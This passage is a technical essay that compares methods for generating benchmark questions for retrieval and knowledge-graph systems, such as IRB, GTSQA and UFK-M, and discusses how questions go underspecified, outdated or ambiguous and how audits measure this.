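Majurski and Matuszek tested whether generated questions measure the same thing as human-written ones. They took twelve existing datasets, most of them passages with human-written questions, generated new questions from the same passages, and tested a range of models on both sets. They then calculated two correlations, each of which equals 1 for perfect agreement. The rank correlation compares the order of the models on the two sets, and the accuracy correlation measures how closely the two sets of scores follow a straight line.

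| Question writer | Rank, multiple choice | Accuracy, multiple choice | Rank, open-ended | Accuracy, open-ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five models pooled | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.72 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.78 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.75 | 0.28 | 0.46 | 0.25 |

The paper's headline figures, 0.91 and 0.74, are for multiple-choice questions from the pooled writers. For open-ended questions, which most RAG developers need, the pooled rank correlation falls to 0.61. GPT-4.1-mini put so much detail into its multiple-choice questions that nearly every model scored close to 100%, so the scores were a poor measure of how good the models were. The small differences between scores still ranked the models in roughly the right order.

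YourBench shows a wider gap between ranks and scores. Shashidhar and colleagues used Wikipedia pages to recreate seven subjects from MMLU, a standard multiple-choice exam for language models, and tested eight models on both versions. They report that average scores ranked the models in the same order on both, a rank correlation of 1. But across the 56 combinations of model and subject, the correlation between accuracy on the two versions was only 0.38. On the new questions, Qwen2.5 72B's score fell from 91% to 52% in social science and rose from 56% to 65% in virology.

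The perfect agreement between the two rankings is also fragile. When the published subject scores are averaged, two pairs of models are less than half a percentage point apart on the new questions, and the averages printed in the paper rank one of those pairs differently on the two versions.

Simple arithmetic explains how faulty questions can leave a ranking intact. Suppose a share f of the questions is faulty, and every model matches the gold answer on a fraction g of those. A model that scores s on the sound questions will then score

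(1 − f)s + fg

overall. This rises with s, so better models still come out ahead. If a fifth of the questions are faulty and every model gets half of them right, models that deserve 90% and 80% will score 82% and 74%. The order survives, but both scores are wrong and the gap has shrunk.

The ranking can be wrong when g differs between models. Suppose the better system searches more widely, finds correct answers that the question writer missed, and matches the gold answer on only 10% of the faulty questions. The weaker system relies on the same passage as the question writer and matches the gold answer on 60% of them. The better system now scores 74% and the weaker one 76%. High rank correlations among models that answer from memory therefore don't guarantee a fair comparison of search systems, and they don't show that the individual questions are sound. On YourBench's new social science questions,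 seven of the eight models scored between 46% and 52%. Very hard questions or many bad gold answers could produce such a cluster.

### Revising a question until it has one short answer

A question writer can keep adding detail until only one answer fits, rather than offering options. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), from the testing company Artificial Analysis, describes an automated agent that wrote 6,000 questions on 42 topics from authoritative sources. The agent revised or removed questions that were ambiguous or depended on knowing a particular source. The remaining questions had to have a short, exact answer, such as a name, date or number, and state the required format. For example, a question about the energy content of coal coke specifies the units and one decimal place.

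One question began as "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" Many cases have, so the agent changed it to "Which Privy Council case decided in 2020 addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" Adding the year and the court, which is the final court of appeal for several Commonwealth countries, rules out most of the alternatives. The new question still has a single answer only if the Privy Council decided just one such case in 2020. Checking this takes more than a passage about one case, but a complete list of the court's decisions would be enough.

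The agent also tests questions on models from several laboratories and removes the easy ones. This makes the benchmark harder, but it could also raise the share of faulty questions, because models will often miss a question that has a wrong gold answer or several right ones. A filter based only on scores will keep these faulty questions along with the difficult ones, so the ambiguity check has to remove them first.

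### Questions that date or give themselves away

The correct answer to a question can change within a week of a model writing it. Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026), in *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, studied when AI products choose to search the web, so they needed facts that the models could not have memorised. They generated 200 multiple-choice questions from news articles published on 17 and 18 November 2025. For each question, GPT-4o-mini reduced an article to a single fact, paraphrased it, picked a keyword as the answer and then wrote the question to fit, which is a simple form of answer-first generation.

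One question was based on the fact that shares of Monster Beverage, a drinks company, reached a new 52-week high on 18 November 2025. It asks when the share price was at its highest "in the past year", without saying when that year ends. The gold answer was right on the day of publication, but any later high would make it wrong. A database of daily prices would not fix this unless the question also named the period. The gold answer is also the latest of the four dates offered, which makes it easy to guess.

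Another question asks which precious metal fell by 3,900 rupees to 125,800 rupees per 10 grams in Delhi. The wording allows only one answer, but anyone who knows roughly what gold costs can choose it without having seen the news. Without searching, the five tested models correctly answered 69% to 79% of the questions they attempted, against 25% for random guessing. They could decline to answer, and did so on 43% to 77% of the questions. Even so, many of the questions were evidently poor tests of whether a system had found the news.

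An automatic uniqueness check had approved both questions. A model rated each option's correctness from 0 to 10, and a question passed only if the gold answer led by at least two points. In the share-price question, the gold answer scored 10 and the other options each scored 0. The check compares the four options, apparently with the source fact in view, so it doesn't account for facts that change. It also doesn't test whether someone could guess the answer. Other questions that passed refer to "the article" without naming it, and one relies on a source fact that gives 18 November 2025 as a Sunday, although it was a Tuesday. Pathirage and Srijomkwan did not have people review the questions, so they give no overall fault rate.

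### Questions written by people

Questions written by people have these faults too. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) re-examined samples from fifteen popular benchmarks to create "platinum" versions with as few errors and ambiguities as possible. They gave each question to several strong models, then inspected by hand every question that at least one model got wrong. In three reading datasets with human-written questions, SQuAD2.0, HotpotQA and DROP, they report problems with up to 30% of examples. Their table lists 66, 86 and 41 badly written questions in samples of 250, which would put the worst dataset at 34%. The true numbers may be higher, because they did not inspect questions on which every model matched the gold answer.

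Most of the problems came from questions so open that nobody could easily list every acceptable answer. Others came from how people wrote the SQuAD2.0 questions that the passage was not supposed to answer. One worker changed "is" to "isn't" in an existing question and produced "What isn't the gender income inequality in Bahrain?"

The 30% and 5.5% figures are not evidence that people write worse questions than Llama 3.3, because the questions were judged by different standards. PubHealthBench's reviewers had to compare only seven options and accepted some ambiguity, while Vendrow and colleagues wanted questions on which any wrong answer would be the model's error. The writers of the reading datasets also expected the reader to have the passage. One of them asked, "What day was the game played on?", which doesn't identify the game unless the reader has the article about Super Bowl 50. Majurski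 and Matuszek therefore needed a model to rewrite most of their human-written questions before they could use them.

Huang and colleagues' classifier also flagged underspecified questions in TriviaQA and FRAMES, so missing passages do not explain every underspecified question. People who write questions about a passage also see about as little of the evidence as a model given a chunk.

A fair comparison would have people and models write questions from the same passages, under the same instructions, and have reviewers judge the questions without knowing who wrote them. Majurski and Matuszek came closest. They had a model rate the clarity of human-written and model-written questions, and the ratings were similar, but a model had already rewritten the human questions to make them clearer.

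## Wikipedia sentences turned into small graphs

People can supply the facts for a benchmark even when a model writes the questions. *IRB*, which researchers at the University of Illinois and NVIDIA published in February 2026, starts from sentences that Wikipedia's editors wrote and supported with citations. Because the source is prose, a language model first turns each sentence into a small knowledge graph. A program then hides one node, and the model writes a question whose answer is that node.

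### From a sentence to a claim

A program collects Wikipedia sentences with citations and keeps those that have a subject, a predicate and an object, which removes headings and fragments. A sentence may make several claims, each with its own citation, so the program splits it at the citations. The pieces often make little sense alone, so a model rewrites each one as a self-contained claim, using the article's title, its introduction and the neighbouring sentences, but no outside knowledge.

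Rewriting is the pipeline's main protection against underspecified questions, but it is imperfect even in the example the model is supposed to imitate. The example adds the full name of the footballer Cristiano Ronaldo, but the finished claim still calls him "United's first Ballon d'Or winner since Best in 1968", so the reader has to know that "United" is Manchester United and "Best" is George Best.

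Next, a model compares each claim with the pages cited for it, and the program keeps the claim only if at least one page explicitly supports it. This guards against absent knowledge, since those pages go into the collection that a RAG system will search. The team found that a "non-negligible portion" of claims failed this check, even though human editors had added the citations. The causes were mostly technical. Some pages were offline, some loaded only part of their text, and others presented the evidence in a video or sound recording.

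### From a claim to a question

A model then extracts triples from the claims and labels each entity with a type, such as person or date. The program rejects a graph if its triples leave out too many of the claims' words. In each remaining graph, it hides the first head (the subject of a triple) that meets five conditions and uses it as the answer. The head must be a named entity, appear in every claim from the sentence and refer to only one thing. Its text must not appear inside another node, because that could give the answer away. No other entity in the graph may fill the same place in the same relation.

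One of the published questions comes from a sentence about a coach named Armstrong. He led the Mississippi State Bulldogs from 2019 to 2024, and his record of 62 wins, 35 losses and 18 draws makes him the "winningest" coach (the one with the most wins) in the team's history. The rewritten claim has to give his full name, James Armstrong, and specify the women's soccer team, because the university has many teams called the Bulldogs. The program hides the name James Armstrong, and the model builds the question by adding one triple at a time. This table reconstructs the steps from the finished question.

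| Triple added (? marks the hidden node) | Question so far |
|---|---|
| (?, winningest head coach of, Bulldogs women's soccer team) | Who is the team's winningest head coach? |
| (?, head coach during, 2019 to 2024) | Who is the team's winningest head coach from 2019 to 2024? |
| (?, compiled, 62 wins, 35 losses and 18 draws) | The same, "who compiled" that record |

The question changes the sentence's meaning. The sentence ranks Armstrong above every coach in the team's history, while the question seems to rank only the coaches from 2019 to 2024, when Armstrong was the only one. The graph stores the dates and the ranking as separate facts about him, so the model can combine them incorrectly. The change is harmless here because the record still identifies Armstrong as the only answer.

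The program also rewords some visible nodes so that a system can't find the answer by matching keywords. It shortens Cristiano Ronaldo to C. Ronaldo, spells out 1.5 as "one point five", and replaces a date with the time elapsed since then. Each change makes the question harder, but some also make it vaguer. "Roughly 9 months ago" could mean any of several weeks, and a system can work out which weeks only if it knows that the question dates from 29 September 2025. The team included that date in its prompts, so the questions are sound as long as later users include it too. Pathirage and Srijomkwan's share-price question had no such reference date.

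### Two hops and false premises

The program makes a two-hop question by merging two graphs when the hidden answer of one is a visible node in the other. The answer to one published question is Tiraspoltransgaz, the largest gas supplier in Transnistria, a breakaway region of Moldova. One graph covers the company, which cut off gas to several buildings of the Moldovan authorities on 28 December 2024. The other covers the region's heating shortages that winter and has Transnistria as its hidden node. The merged question names neither the company nor the region. It asks for the largest gas supplier in "a specific region" that had those shortages, and adds that the company cut off gas to the buildings.

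A system is supposed to identify the region and then the company, but it can skip the region by searching directly for the company that cut off the buildings. Merging guarantees that the question contains two connected facts, but not that answering it requires both.

False-premise questions test whether a system notices that a question assumes something false. The program alters a visible node by rule, giving a person a random surname, replacing a country with another, or changing a date or quantity. One question is which geological formation in Peru contains fossils of *Sinoeocrinus lui*. The original country was presumably China, given the prefix "Sino-". The gold answer is "False premise question".

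A false-premise question needs an empty answer set, and a random change doesn't ensure one. The sentence gives the original country but doesn't establish that the fact is false for the replacement. A fossil species from China is unlikely to turn up in Peru as well. But if the sentence said that a company had a factory in Japan and the program changed Japan to Vietnam, the new premise could easily be true, because many companies have factories in both, and a system that answered correctly would be marked wrong.

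### Why a model still has to check for other answers

The same gap affects the ordinary questions. Let G be the graph from one sentence and W an imaginary graph of every fact in the world. Every triple in G is also in W, so for a question q that adds up conditions in this way,

A_G(q) ⊆ A_W(q)

where the subscript shows which graph supplies the answers. The condition that no other entity may fill the same place helps to keep A_G(q) down to one member, but A_W(q) can be much larger. Suppose the sentence had said only that Armstrong coached the Bulldogs. The graph would contain one coach, and the question "Who coached the Bulldogs?" would have several correct answers.

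Such questions come partly from the method, although *IRB* calls them an "inevitable byproduct" and attributes them to ambiguities in the extracted facts. "Armstrong coached the Bulldogs" is clear once the team is known, but it can become ambiguous when the program removes Armstrong's name, because other people may also have coached the team. A query over a large existing graph such as Wikidata could find some of them, but a graph built from one sentence contains no other facts to search.

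The team therefore has a model judge whether each question has one answer or several. The model doesn't see the source and relies on general knowledge. The team tells it that "the film that premiered at Cannes" in a given year could be any of many films, despite the word "the". A question about a book on implicit bias and health that a named author published in 2015 is acceptable, because there is very probably only one such book. This is a sensible way to catch obvious cases, but the model only estimates whether a second answer is likely and doesn't search for one. It also can't label a question as having no answer, so it can't detect when a premise meant to be false happens to be true.

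### A cent per question, and an audit

The team ran the pipeline on 2,000 recent Wikipedia articles, half from 2024 and half from 2025. GPT-4.1-mini produced 1,838 questions in 16 hours for about $18, or roughly one cent each. A single graph can yield up to three questions, but the run averaged less than one per article, so the filters presumably removed many candidates. The paper does not report how many each filter removed. *The Illinois Retrieval Benchmark* (Taleka, 2025) describes an earlier project that produced 117,234 questions from 57,671 facts, or about two per fact.

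The team drew 1,000 of the 1,838 questions for a benchmark called IRB1K. Single-hop questions make up 73.8% of it, false-premise questions 20% and two-hop questions 6.2%. Two-hop questions are presumably rare because they need two graphs that happen to fit together.

Student volunteers checked 200 random questions. Two of them judged each question independently and discussed any disagreement.

| Result of the audit | Questions | Share |
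|---|---|---|
| Passed every check | 189 | 94.5% |
| Malformed question | 10 | 5% |
| Unnecessary fact | 0 | 0% |
| Invalid answer | 1 | 0.5% |

With 200 questions, the 95% confidence interval for the pass rate is about 90% to 97%. Reviewers found only one question whose answer was invalid because it had alternatives, but there were probably more. They had to reject a question if its premise allowed several answers, but their instructions did not require them to search for other answers. They worked from the claims behind the question, which mention only the intended answer. They also stopped checking a question at its first failure, so nobody checked the answers to the ten malformed questions.

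The zero for unnecessary facts is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the written instructions told reviewers to tick a claim if it held "any information" useful for answering. The claim about heating shortages in Transnistria meets that standard, even though a system can find the gas company without it.

The researchers trace most of the malformed questions to errors in extracting the graph, where the model gave a node the wrong type or lost information. The type determines what the question asks for, so if the model labels a team as a person, the question will begin with "Who" and ask for an individual.

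Information gets lost because a triple links only two things, while many facts involve more. In an example from the extraction instructions, Ronaldo makes his debut in Spain's top league against Deportivo La Coruña on 29 August and scores a penalty in a 3–2 home win. The example's answer gives four triples, each starting with Ronaldo, and none records that the debut and the win were the same match. The check for missing words wouldn't detect this, since all the important words are there.

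Putting the facts back together can also produce bad grammar. A court ruling on tariffs involves a court, a date, a person and a finding. In one example the question writer is meant to follow, the resulting question begins "Who was ruled by the United States Court of International Trade". A model later tidies the wording, but it must keep every clause and every deliberately vague phrase, which is why the Transnistria question contains "specific region".

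The audit shows that the finished questions are good, but not how much the graph contributes. The team argues that prompting a model directly with the extracted facts gives little control over the topic or the number of hops. That is a fair reason to use a graph, since a program can decide in advance which node to hide. But neither the main experiments nor the appendices compare the quality of questions from the two methods. PubHealthBench also had a pass rate of 94.5%, without any graph, so a high pass rate alone is no evidence that the graph helps. The matching rates don't show that the methods are equally good, though, because PubHealthBench's reviewers judged multiple-choice questions by a fairly lenient standard. A proper test would give a model the same rewritten claims without the triples, apply the same uniqueness check and have reviewers judge both sets of questions without knowing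 which method produced them.

### Scores with and without documents

The team tested eight models on IRB1K, both from memory (closed-book) and with five documents found by search. The table shows five of these models. The averages for ordinary questions combine the published single-hop and two-hop scores, weighted by the number of questions.

| Correct answers (%) | Ordinary, closed-book | Ordinary, with search | False-premise, closed-book | False-premise, with search |
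|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 38.6 | 82.6 | 24.0 | 50.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 27.7 | 81.3 | 1.0 | 2.8 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10.9 | 79.5 | 10.0 | 1.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 10.4 | 77.2 | 39.5 | 22.8 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 7.3 | 71.9 | 31.0 | 20.5 |

The jump on ordinary questions is good evidence that most of them are not generic. But GPT-5 answered more than a third of them from memory, which is a substantial leakage error by Liu and colleagues' measure.

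Using recent articles also helps keep closed-book scores low. GPT-5's training data ended in September 2024, and it answered 48.4% of the questions with supporting pages from 2024 but only 30.4% of those with pages from 2025. Any method that wrote questions from the same articles would have this advantage, with or without a graph. The advantage will fade as newer models are trained on more of the facts, but developers can generate new questions for a cent each.

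Searching made three of the five models worse on false-premise questions. The team suggests that having documents makes a model more likely to answer the question instead of rejecting it. DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout did well from memory mainly because they tended to call any question false. A reply is correct only if it states that the question has a false premise, so a system that named the right formation and pointed out that it is not in Peru could be marked wrong. However, the prompt did tell the models which phrase to use.

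The scores also show that the list of pages that count as evidence is incomplete. Among ordinary questions that a model had failed from memory and for which the search had missed at least one cited page, the models still answered 40% to 54% correctly. They may have pieced some answers together from partial evidence, but the team also suggests that other pages contained the answers. Wikipedia's editors cite only enough sources to support a sentence, so the list can leave out other pages that support it. *RARE* (Cho and Lee, 2026) describes the same problem in financial reports, legal codes and patents, where many documents repeat the same information. A search tool can then lose marks for returning a page that answers the question.

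## Wikidata questions checked by running a query

Wikidata, a free knowledge graph that volunteers edit, covers more than a hundred million entities, so a query over it can find many of the alternative answers that are absent from *IRB*'s one-sentence graphs. *Ground-Truth Subgraphs for Better Training and Evaluation of Knowledge Graph Augmented LLMs* (Cattaneo, Luschi and Justus, 2025) uses Wikidata to check questions that a language model has written. The paper calls its method SynthKGQA (KGQA stands for knowledge graph question answering) and the resulting dataset GTSQA.

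### From a sample to a query

A program starts at a random entity and adds neighbours until it has a connected subgraph, typically of 20 to 100 triples. It favours entities with few links, so that the sample extends several hops instead of collecting facts about one famous entity. For GTSQA, GPT-4.1 received the sample and instructions to write a question that needs a set number of the sample's triples, at most six. The answer had to be one entity in the sample, "unique and not ambiguous". The model also listed the entities named in the question and the triples it had used, and wrote a SPARQL query to find every answer in Wikidata.

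The program then runs the query over the whole graph. It discards the question if the results don't include the model's answer, or if any triple or named entity on the model's lists isn't used to produce them. This removes questions based on invented facts and questions with faulty queries. Only 10% to 25% of the candidates reach the final dataset. A second model rewords these to sound more natural.

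The samples came from a smaller graph that other researchers had extracted from a 2015 copy of Wikidata. Cattaneo and colleagues therefore also ran each query on a copy of Wikidata from 20 July 2025 and dropped questions that relied on outdated facts. GTSQA has 32,099 questions, 30,477 for training systems and 1,622 for testing.

### A second director

One training question is about a film version of *The Vicomte of Bragelonne*, a novel by Alexandre Dumas. It describes the work as "the Italian film, originally in French" and asks for the director's name. The model had four triples about a film called *Le Vicomte de Bragelonne* and gave its director, Fernando Cerchio, as the answer. With names in place of Wikidata's code numbers, the query is:

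```
SELECT ?answer WHERE {
  ?film  country_of_origin  Italy ;
         original_language  French ;
         based_on           The_Vicomte_of_Bragelonne ;
         director           ?answer . }
```

The terms that begin with a question mark are blanks. The query returns the director of every film that meets the first three conditions. Two films in Wikidata meet them.

| Relation | First film | Second film |
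|---|---|---|
| Title | *Le Vicomte de Bragelonne* | *Le Masque de fer* |
| Country of origin | Italy | Italy |
| Original language | French | French |
| Based on | *The Vicomte of Bragelonne* | *The Vicomte of Bragelonne* |
| Director | Fernando Cerchio | Henri Decoin |

Decoin and Cerchio are equally good answers, so a gold answer of only "Cerchio" would repeat the mistake about pump P-2. The same query on the smaller graph returns only Cerchio, even though that graph has 2.5 million entities.

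GTSQA records both directors. A complete list like this is a determinate answer because the question's conditions and the data fix who belongs on it. GTSQA's questions have 1.53 answers on average. In the test set, the average is 1.28, and 85.9% of the questions have exactly one answer.

The wording of the film question doesn't fit the list, though, because "the Italian film" implies that there is only one. The model wrote the question before the program ran the query, under an instruction to make the answer unique, and nothing in the procedure changes the wording when the query returns more than one answer. A system that names only Cerchio has answered the question as written. It would get full marks on Cattaneo and colleagues' main score, which requires only one correct answer, but only 50% on recall, the share of gold answers found. Asking "Which directors made such films?" would solve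 the problem.

*ListQA* (2026) is a benchmark of questions that people wrote from Wikipedia tables, with lists as answers. An audit of 481 questions found 8 errors, most of which also came from ambiguous wording rather than wrong facts.

### Spare clues and circular questions

The film question also contains a clue it doesn't need. Without the condition about Italy, the query still returns the same two directors. Cattaneo and colleagues call a question minimal if it has no such spare clue. Let E be the set of entities that the question names, and let q_T be the question reduced to the clues in a smaller set T. The question is minimal if

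A(q_T) ≠ A(q) for every T ⊊ E

Removing a clue either leaves the set of answers unchanged or enlarges it, so in a minimal question every clue rules out at least one answer that the other clues would allow. The program tests this by running the query for each smaller set of clues.

Another question asks which instrument both Yehonatan Geffen's child and Francis Lickerish play. Wikidata lists guitar, piano and voice for Geffen's child but only guitar for Lickerish, so a system can ignore the clue about Geffen's child. The question has a single answer but is easier than it looks. About a quarter of the training questions (7,852) have an unnecessary clue like this, but none of the test questions do. The same check would probably have flagged the unnecessary clue about heating shortages in *IRB*'s question about the gas supplier in Transnistria.

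Minimality guarantees that a system needs every clue in a question, but the system may still be able to skip steps. One question is about the canonization status of Gregory the Illuminator's grandchild. It names only one entity, so there is no clue to remove. The system is meant to find Gregory's son, then his grandson, and then the grandson's status, "saint". Gregory is a saint too, so a system that looks up his status instead also gives the right answer.

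A separate rule prevents circular questions, which contain their own answer. The triples behind a GTSQA question must form a tree (connected and without loops), and each end of the tree must be either the answer or an entity named in the question. If a question named its own answer as a clue, the path from the clue to the answer would loop back to its start, and the program would reject the question. Another dataset, which lacks this rule, includes a question with the gold answer "city" about which type of "city or town" is the same concept as the English word "city".

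### How clear the questions are

The test questions had to pass one more filter. GPT-4o-mini received each question with the triples needed to answer it, and had to answer correctly on both attempts. If it failed, it tried again with the wording from before the second model changed it. Of 1,630 candidates, 1,575 passed as reworded and 47 passed only in their original form. Cattaneo and colleagues dropped the remaining 8, because 6 were ambiguous and 2 had failed due to misspellings or exact matching.

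A filter like this removes hard questions along with bad ones, because a model can fail on either. It seems to have done little harm here, since none of the eight failures was attributed to difficulty, but the test set can't contain any question that GPT-4o-mini can't work out from the relevant facts. The filter is also a weak test for ambiguity, because the model is given only the facts that support the gold answer and not those that support alternatives. Given only the record for pump P-2, any model would answer "Which pump failed repeatedly?" with "P-2", even if other pumps had also failed repeatedly. The 0.5% of questions dropped is therefore a poor estimate of how many are ambiguous.

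Human annotators provide better evidence. Three people who had not worked on the project checked 150 test questions, with two people rating each question.

| Share of the 150 questions (%) | Both gave the top rating | Both found it acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Fluent and natural | 62.7 | 92.0 |
| Clear and unambiguous | 85.3 | 92.7 |
| Question matches query | 73.3 | 92.0 |

A question could be somewhat ambiguous and still be acceptable if one reading was clearly more plausible. In each of the other 11 questions, only one annotator saw at least two plausible readings that could change the answer. The published percentages imply that at least one annotator found some fault with the clarity of 22 questions, and that the other saw no problem in 19 of them. That gives a kappa of about 0.06, compared with 0.39 for PubHealthBench's reviewers. Kappa tends to be low when faults are rare, but readers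 evidently differ a lot in which ambiguities they notice. The sample included extra questions with rare graph shapes, so 92.7% is not an estimate for the whole dataset.

The rewording step can introduce errors that go undetected because the query has already run. One original question asks for a baseball film that Metro-Goldwyn-Mayer and Clarence Brown produced. The reworded version asks for one that Brown directed. He did both jobs on *Angels in the Outfield*, which is presumably the intended answer, but the same change would make the question wrong for a film whose producer and director were different people.

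Few of the test questions seem to be generic. Working from memory, GPT-4.1 found a correct answer to 34% of them, more than any other model tested without the graph. The best system that searched the graph reached 78%.

### Wrong answers in older benchmarks

Researchers derived questions from knowledge graphs long before language models could write them, often with poor results. In *Diagnosing and Addressing Pitfalls in KG-RAG Datasets*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) checked more than 1,000 questions from 16 datasets by hand and judged 57% correct on average. Cattaneo and colleagues cite that paper's estimate that only 30% to 60% of the questions in widely used graph-based benchmarks are factually correct, a range that refers to the first three datasets in this table.

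| Dataset | Where the questions came from | Sample | Correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebQSP | Search-engine suggestions, answered by crowd workers | 100 | 52.0 |
| CWQ | WebQSP's queries, made more complex by a program | 300 | 49.3 |
| GrailQA | Generated queries, put into words by people | 60 | 30.0 |
| MetaQA | A graph of facts about films | 60 | 20.0 |
| FreeBaseQA | Trivia questions matched to a graph | 60 | 98.7 |

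The samples are small. With 60 questions, the 95% confidence interval for GrailQA runs from about 20% to 43%.

Some of the answers are wrong because they are out of date. WebQSP, CWQ and GrailQA all use Freebase, a knowledge graph whose maintenance ended in 2016. WebQSP still gives Ollanta Humala as the president of Peru "now", although he left office that year. Answers like this were once correct, so the datasets had fewer errors when they were new than the audit suggests.

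Other answers were never right. WebQSP's answer to where Andy Murray started playing tennis is "2005". Some are incomplete, such as the gold answer for the supporters of the British coat of arms, which includes the lion but not the unicorn. CWQ inherits WebQSP's errors and has new ones, because combining queries by program can produce nonsense. One CWQ question is about the time zone of the place where the time zone is Central Western, and its gold answers are forms of government.

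Some questions are also ambiguously worded. "What does George Wilson do for a living?" came from a search engine, and whoever typed it presumably had a particular George Wilson in mind, but the name belongs to several athletes and to characters in *The Great Gatsby* and *Dennis the Menace*. Zhang and colleagues give examples of each cause but no counts, so it isn't clear which caused the most problems. A dataset can also have correct answers and still be of little use for testing retrieval. GPT-4o answered 90% of FreeBaseQA's questions without using the graph.

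### A rival dataset

Zhang and colleagues built a replacement called KGQAGen-10k, with 10,787 questions. GPT-4.1 starts with an entity from a list of important Wikipedia topics and expands a subgraph around it until the model judges that there is enough material. It then writes a question, its answers and a SPARQL query. If the query's results don't match the model's answers, GPT-4o-mini can revise the query up to three times, whereas SynthKGQA would discard the question. Zhang and colleagues checked 300 of the finished questions and found 289 (96.3%) correct.

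The 11 failures show what can go wrong even when a query runs. One question asks which owner of the Shroud of Turin is a dynastic house. The gold answer correctly includes the House of Savoy, but it also includes two individuals and "pope". The query seems to have returned the shroud's owners without checking which were dynasties. Revising queries may encourage such errors, because the model is instructed to make the query return results and to avoid filters unless strictly necessary. It can then drop a condition from the query but leave it in the question. Zhang and colleagues first describe the check as requiring identical sets of answers, but they say in their error analysis that any overlap is enough.

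Another gold answer is "Q9397141", the code of a Wikidata entity with no English name. *Evolve on Graph* (2026), a later method that generates queries to train question-answering systems, discards any query that returns nothing, too many results, or answers with no name.

Cattaneo and colleagues, who were comparing KGQAGen-10k with their own competing dataset, report two more faults in it. Both datasets are public, so others can check the claims. The first fault is that 9.4% of KGQAGen-10k's test questions contain their own answer. Zhang and colleagues found only two such questions in their audit of 300, perhaps because they looked mainly for wrong answers, and the answer to such a question can be correct.

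The second is that in 70.8% of the test questions, the entity the subgraph grew from is also one of the answers. According to Cattaneo and colleagues, Zhang's team then gave this entity to the graph-search systems as their starting point, which leaked the answer. That would undermine the published scores but not the questions. How much the leak helped is unclear, since the graph-search systems that used GPT-4o scored only 5 to 6 percentage points higher than GPT-4o alone.

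They also compare how often a model fails when given the right facts, which is on 10.4% of the questions in KGQAGen-10k and 0.5% in GTSQA. This comparison overstates GTSQA's advantage. The 10.4% is based on exact matching, and falls to 7.8% when a language model also accepts equivalent answers. The 0.5% counts only questions the model failed in both wordings, while it failed 3.4% in the first wording. GTSQA still has the lower failure rate, even though its test used a weaker model and required two correct attempts.

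### What a query can prove

Let S be the sampled subgraph, K the whole of Wikidata and W, as before, the graph of every fact in the world. If Wikidata's facts are true and the question only adds up conditions, then

A_S(q) ⊆ A_K(q) ⊆ A_W(q)

Running the query computes A_K(q), so the list of answers is provably complete relative to Wikidata, but Wikidata may lack some correct answers. *Machine Knowledge* (2020), a survey of how researchers build knowledge graphs, describes this in terms of the open-world assumption, under which a statement missing from a graph may still be true. Even an absurd question, such as whether Bob Dylan wrote the anthem of Vanuatu, gets the answer "maybe" unless something in the graph rules it out. Galárraga (2016) points out in *Predicting Completeness in Knowledge Bases* that the graphs also don't indicate which of their parts are complete.

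How much this matters depends on the question. For the composer of Tuvalu's national anthem, Wikidata's answer is very likely complete. Another GTSQA question is which reality TV star and businessperson went to the University of Pennsylvania. The query finds only people for whom editors have recorded all three facts, so it could easily miss others.

A system that searches only the same graph has no access to the missing answers, so the gap has little effect on its score. A system that searches the web may find those answers and get no credit for them. The same is true of a system that infers missing relations, such as the one Georgiev, Naidu and colleagues (2026) describe in *UltRAG*. Their team, which includes all three of GTSQA's creators, chose to estimate missing relations because knowledge graphs are incomplete.

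Missing facts cause worse errors when a question involves counting or negation. GTSQA includes neither type, but SynthKGQA can generate both. One example is how many songs by the country singer Neal McCoy came out on Atlantic Records, for which the query returns 21. If Wikidata is missing even one song, that count is wrong, whereas a list of the 21 songs would only be incomplete. Another example is which mushers took part in the 1997 Yukon Quest, a sled dog race, without winning it. If Wikidata didn't record who won, the query would wrongly include the winner.

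The printed query for the Yukon Quest seems to fail even with complete data. It excludes anyone with a "winner" relation from the musher to the race, but Wikidata records that relation from the race to the musher, so the query excludes nobody. Running a query can verify a question only if the two have the same meaning, and running it doesn't test that. *How Benchmark Graph Construction Shapes Multi-Hop KG Navigation* (2026) gives a simple example from PathQuestion, an older dataset, in which a question's wording describes Joseph P. Kennedy Sr. as a daughter. GTSQA's annotators compared questions with queries, but only for the 150 questions in their sample.

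Keeping the query makes it easy to update the answers. For example, one GTSQA question is about who leads the government in the capital of a French canton, and the answer can change at any election. Developers can run the query again on a newer copy of Wikidata and replace the gold answer, which WebQSP's users could not do after Freebase closed. They also need to give the systems the date the question refers to, as *IRB*'s prompts did.

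## Factory questions written after the database has given the answer

SynthKGQA's model wrote each question before the program ran the query, so it wrote a question about "the Italian film" when there were two. In answer-first generation, a program computes the answer first, and the model then writes a question to fit it. Dragic, Rio and Ifrah (2026), in *Schema-Agnostic Graph Reasoning Agent for Hybrid Knowledge Graphs*, used this order to build UFK-M, a benchmark about an invented bicycle factory. They took inspiration from the factories that are clients of Oplit, the company where they work.

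A founding text of about 7,000 words describes the factory's rules, concepts and performance measures. A database holds the factory's records. A knowledge graph, which Dragic and colleagues call the semantic layer, restates the founding text as nodes and relations and links them to the database's tables. The smaller version of the benchmark has 32 tables and 148 questions. The larger one, which they used for most of their tests, has 64 tables, 174,006 rows and 258 questions.

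### Query first, question last

A model receives a sample of table and column descriptions and writes an SQL program over those tables, which the database then runs. A filter keeps the result only if it is "non-empty and non-degenerate" and has at most ten rows. Dragic and colleagues don't define "degenerate", but it presumably covers results such as a single blank value. The model then writes an English question that the result answers.

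Most of these steps guard against a particular fault, as the invented pump table can illustrate.

| Step | What it guards against | Pump example |
|---|---|---|
| Model writes SQL from table descriptions | Generic questions | No column records causes, so no query matches "What makes pump seals fail?" |
| Database runs the SQL | Absent knowledge | A query for the maker's replacement interval fails |
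| Filter discards empty results | False premises | A query for pumps with exactly six failures returns nothing |
| Filter discards results of more than ten rows | Answers too long to mark easily | A list of every repair at a large plant could run to hundreds of rows |
| Model writes the question | Nothing | "Which pump failed repeatedly?" is still possible |

The filter keeps only questions that have an answer in the data, so UFK-M can't test whether a system detects a missing answer.

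The method is good at producing questions whose answers aren't written down anywhere, so a model that read one document at a time would rarely come up with such questions. Of the 258 questions, 111 need at least two SQL joins, each of which matches rows from one table with rows from another.

### Repairing the pump questions

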